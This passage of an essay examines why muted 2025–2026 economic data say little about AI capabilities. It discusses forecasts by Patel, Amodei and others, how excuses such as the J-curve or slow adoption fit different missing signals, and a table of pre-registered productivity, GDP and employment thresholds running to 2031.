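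If a forecaster had predicted those AI abilities in January, a sceptic who judged the prediction from economic data alone would have wrongly concluded in December that it had failed. Economic statistics that show little change are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can do remarkable things.

The trial doesn't go as far as AGI, however. Very few people prove theorems for a living, and Patel says that information technology is about 1% of the economy, with well-scoped coding only a small part of that. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize Problems but can't be his video editor. AGI could do that job and most other office jobs, so its effects should be much easier to see.

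Patel's forecasts show that technical progress can persuade people that superintelligence is near even when AI revenue is far below what they would expect from AGI. In December 2025 he wrote that if AGI existed, firms would be paying trillions of dollars a year for it. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030 because of progress in mathematics and in automating AI research. AI revenue had also grown quickly, but OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion a year was still a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions that he says knowledge workers earn.

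The lack of a signal in the statistics is much more informative about claims that AI would affect the economy quickly. Anyone who predicted that AI able to solve famous mathematical problems would transform productivity within months was wrong. The statistics also count against Greg Brockman's view that OpenAI reached AGI in September, if AGI means a system that could replace most office workers and if firms can adopt such a system quickly. But a few months is a short time to test that view.

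Data from 2026 did very little to test longer-term forecasts. Korinek and colleagues write that the muted data so far are consistent both with AI's effects staying modest and with the economy being at the very beginning of a much more extreme change. The scenarios in their model hardly differ before 2028, so 2026 would have looked much the same in all of them.

### Which excuses are open to which signals

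If the signals are still missing at the end of 2029, insiders will have explanations ready, but some will account for one statistic and not another.

| Missing signal | Could the J-curve explain it? | Could slow adoption explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| An extra 1–2 points of productivity growth | Yes | Yes |
| GDP growth of 10% | No, because firms would need trillions of dollars of new uncounted investment | Yes |
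| A steep fall in junior employment in exposed occupations | No | Yes |
| Unemployment of 10% | No | Yes |

The J-curve arises because productivity statistics miss some investment, such as firms' work on new processes. Employment counts don't depend on measuring that investment, so if employment of young workers in exposed occupations recovered by 2029, uncounted investment could not explain the recovery.

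A firm's investment phase could also affect employment. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that Jason Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have hired many people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, most have not used AI on any real scale, and perhaps 10% have made it work and gained a lot. Hiring by the first group could offset job losses elsewhere and so hide them in total employment figures. It would be less likely to hide losses among junior paralegals or customer service staff, since they don't usually install AI systems.

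Slow adoption could explain all four missing signals. But an insider who forecast fast economic effects can't defend her view of AI this way without admitting that her economic forecast was wrong.

Unemployment could also be low because young people are returning to university or because the government is paying firms to keep staff. An insider could reasonably cite either explanation, provided that enrolment or payments had risen.

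### Explanations added afterwards

Every economic forecast relies on background assumptions, such as no war or financial crisis. If the forecast fails, the forecaster can blame one of these assumptions and keep the main idea. Sometimes that is correct. If a pandemic closed offices in 2028, AI companies would not be to blame for a bad year.

A good explanation predicts something new that could turn out to be false. For example, someone could check the claim that firms are still reorganising and that those that began in 2026 will show gains by mid-2029. Messer's argument that the data won't show the AI boom until companies start building instead of cutting costs gives no date, so weak data could never refute it.

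Even when nobody is making excuses, a forecast's wording can make it unclear how much a missing signal should count against it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AGI arriving in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Both statements can be true, because a forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half of its probability on later years. But if 2027 turned out to be an ordinary year, readers who knew only the title would think the forecast had failed, while readers of the note would count it only slightly against the forecast.

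Sceptics also change their tests after AI passes them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that computer scientists used to say the time to panic would be when AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Now that it has, he complains, some of them say nobody ever doubted it could and name another task that AI has not yet done.

Patel defended some of this in December 2025. He wrote that if he had seen the 2025 models in 2020, he would have been certain they could automate half of knowledge work. They couldn't, so he concluded that knowledge work involved more than he had realised. That was a reasonable lesson from a failed prediction, and he made it testable by naming the missing ability, learning on the job as people do. His defence doesn't extend to a sceptic who names a new task each year without saying what would follow if AI did it.

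### Why a boom or job losses would not prove AGI

People could just as easily read too much into strong productivity growth. Productivity grew 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, beating the 2.8% that forecasters expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). If growth kept beating forecasts for another year, many people would credit AI, and some would say that AGI had arrived.

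Productivity could rise a lot without AGI. Furman expects productivity growth to increase from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, and says that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do. If he is right, growth could accelerate in 2028 because firms had learned to use the models of 2026, even if AI had not improved since. Carollo and colleagues trace the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI, which is another reason not to assume that AI is behind any acceleration.

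Job losses are just as ambiguous. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same Chinese reporter about an executive whose company had blamed AI for layoffs. In private, the executive said it had simply hired too many people. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* makes a related error when it counts slower wage growth in exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023 as early evidence for its model, because most of that period came before ChatGPT's release.

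Unemployment has reached 10% three times since 1980, in 1982, 2009 and 2020, and AI caused none of those rises. Unemployment of 10% in May 2030 would technically fulfil Amodei's forecast, but if GDP had also fallen by 3%, an ordinary recession would be the obvious explanation.

Some combinations of statistics would be much harder to explain without AI. Average unemployment fell in every year since 1950 in which US GDP grew by 5% or more, so the combination Amodei described at Davos, growth of 5% or more with sharply rising unemployment, would be very unusual. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues suggests two others: labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. A recession would not normally raise electricians' pay while lowering lawyers'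 pay.

Even these patterns would be evidence of powerful AI but not necessarily of AGI, because a system that could do only half of office work might produce all of them.

### Thresholds and reading dates

The best protection against all these mistakes is to choose the tests before the results are known. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* sets a good example, despite its use of the wage data. It lists eleven predictions, each with an indicator, a data source and a result that would refute it. One covers the growth of AI capabilities, so a reader can tell whether a failed forecast was wrong about AI or about the economy.

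A financial bet also fixes the terms in advance. Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Winning the bet would not show that Amodei was wrong, because growth of 12% would prove him right and they would still win.

The table proposes six tests of rapid economic effects. A result between the two thresholds should count as undecided.

| First reading | Figure | Supports rapid effects | Counts against them | Read again |
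|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | GDP growth in 2027 | 4% or more | Below 3% | September 2028 |
| July 2028 | Employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations in June 2028 (November 2022 = 100) | 70 or less | 80 or more | Monthly |
| March 2029 | Average productivity growth, 2027–2028 | 4% or more | Below 3% | November 2029 |
| January 2030 | GDP growth in 2029 | 5% or more | Below 4% | September 2030 |
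| June 2030 | Unemployment in May 2030 | 10% or more | Below 10% | January 2031 |
| March 2031 | Average productivity growth, 2027–2030 | 3.5% or more | Below 2.5% | November 2031 |

The employment thresholds come from Amodei's forecast. The employment figure was about 89 in June 2026 and would have to fall to 50 by May 2030 for half of these jobs to disappear. A steady decline would bring it to about 66 by June 2028, while recent trends would leave it between 79 and 84. A figure of 80 or more at that point would nearly refute the forecast, which could then come true only if firms stopped almost all junior hiring or dismissed many of the juniors they already had.

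The productivity thresholds assume that yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the larger of the plausible estimates, and leave some room for revisions. If the trend were still 1.5%, a two-year average of 4% or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the trend had risen to 5%, an average below 3% would occur about 6% of the time. Four years of data are less noisy, so the 2031 test can check for a smaller acceleration, to about 4%.

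The second readings allow for the annual September update of the national accounts, which reaches the productivity figures in November. The Bureau of Economic Analysis overhauls the accounts about every five years and last did so in 2023, so the September 2028 update may change what counts as output. Comparisons of growth before and after that update should use the revised figures for both periods.

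The 2031 reading matters most for insiders with later dates. If AGI arrived in mid-2029, as Hassabis's forecast allows, and firms needed a year to use it, the effect would first appear in figures for the second half of 2030. Annual data for 2030 would show only part of the effect, so people should also look at the quarterly figures.

At each reading, someone should also record whether AI has met a fixed definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would be suitable because it specifies the share of tasks, the standard of work and the cost. If AI meets the definition in 2028 but all six tests fail, the insiders will have been right about AI but wrong about its effect on the economy. If AI has not met the definition by 2031, their timelines will have been wrong regardless of the economic results.
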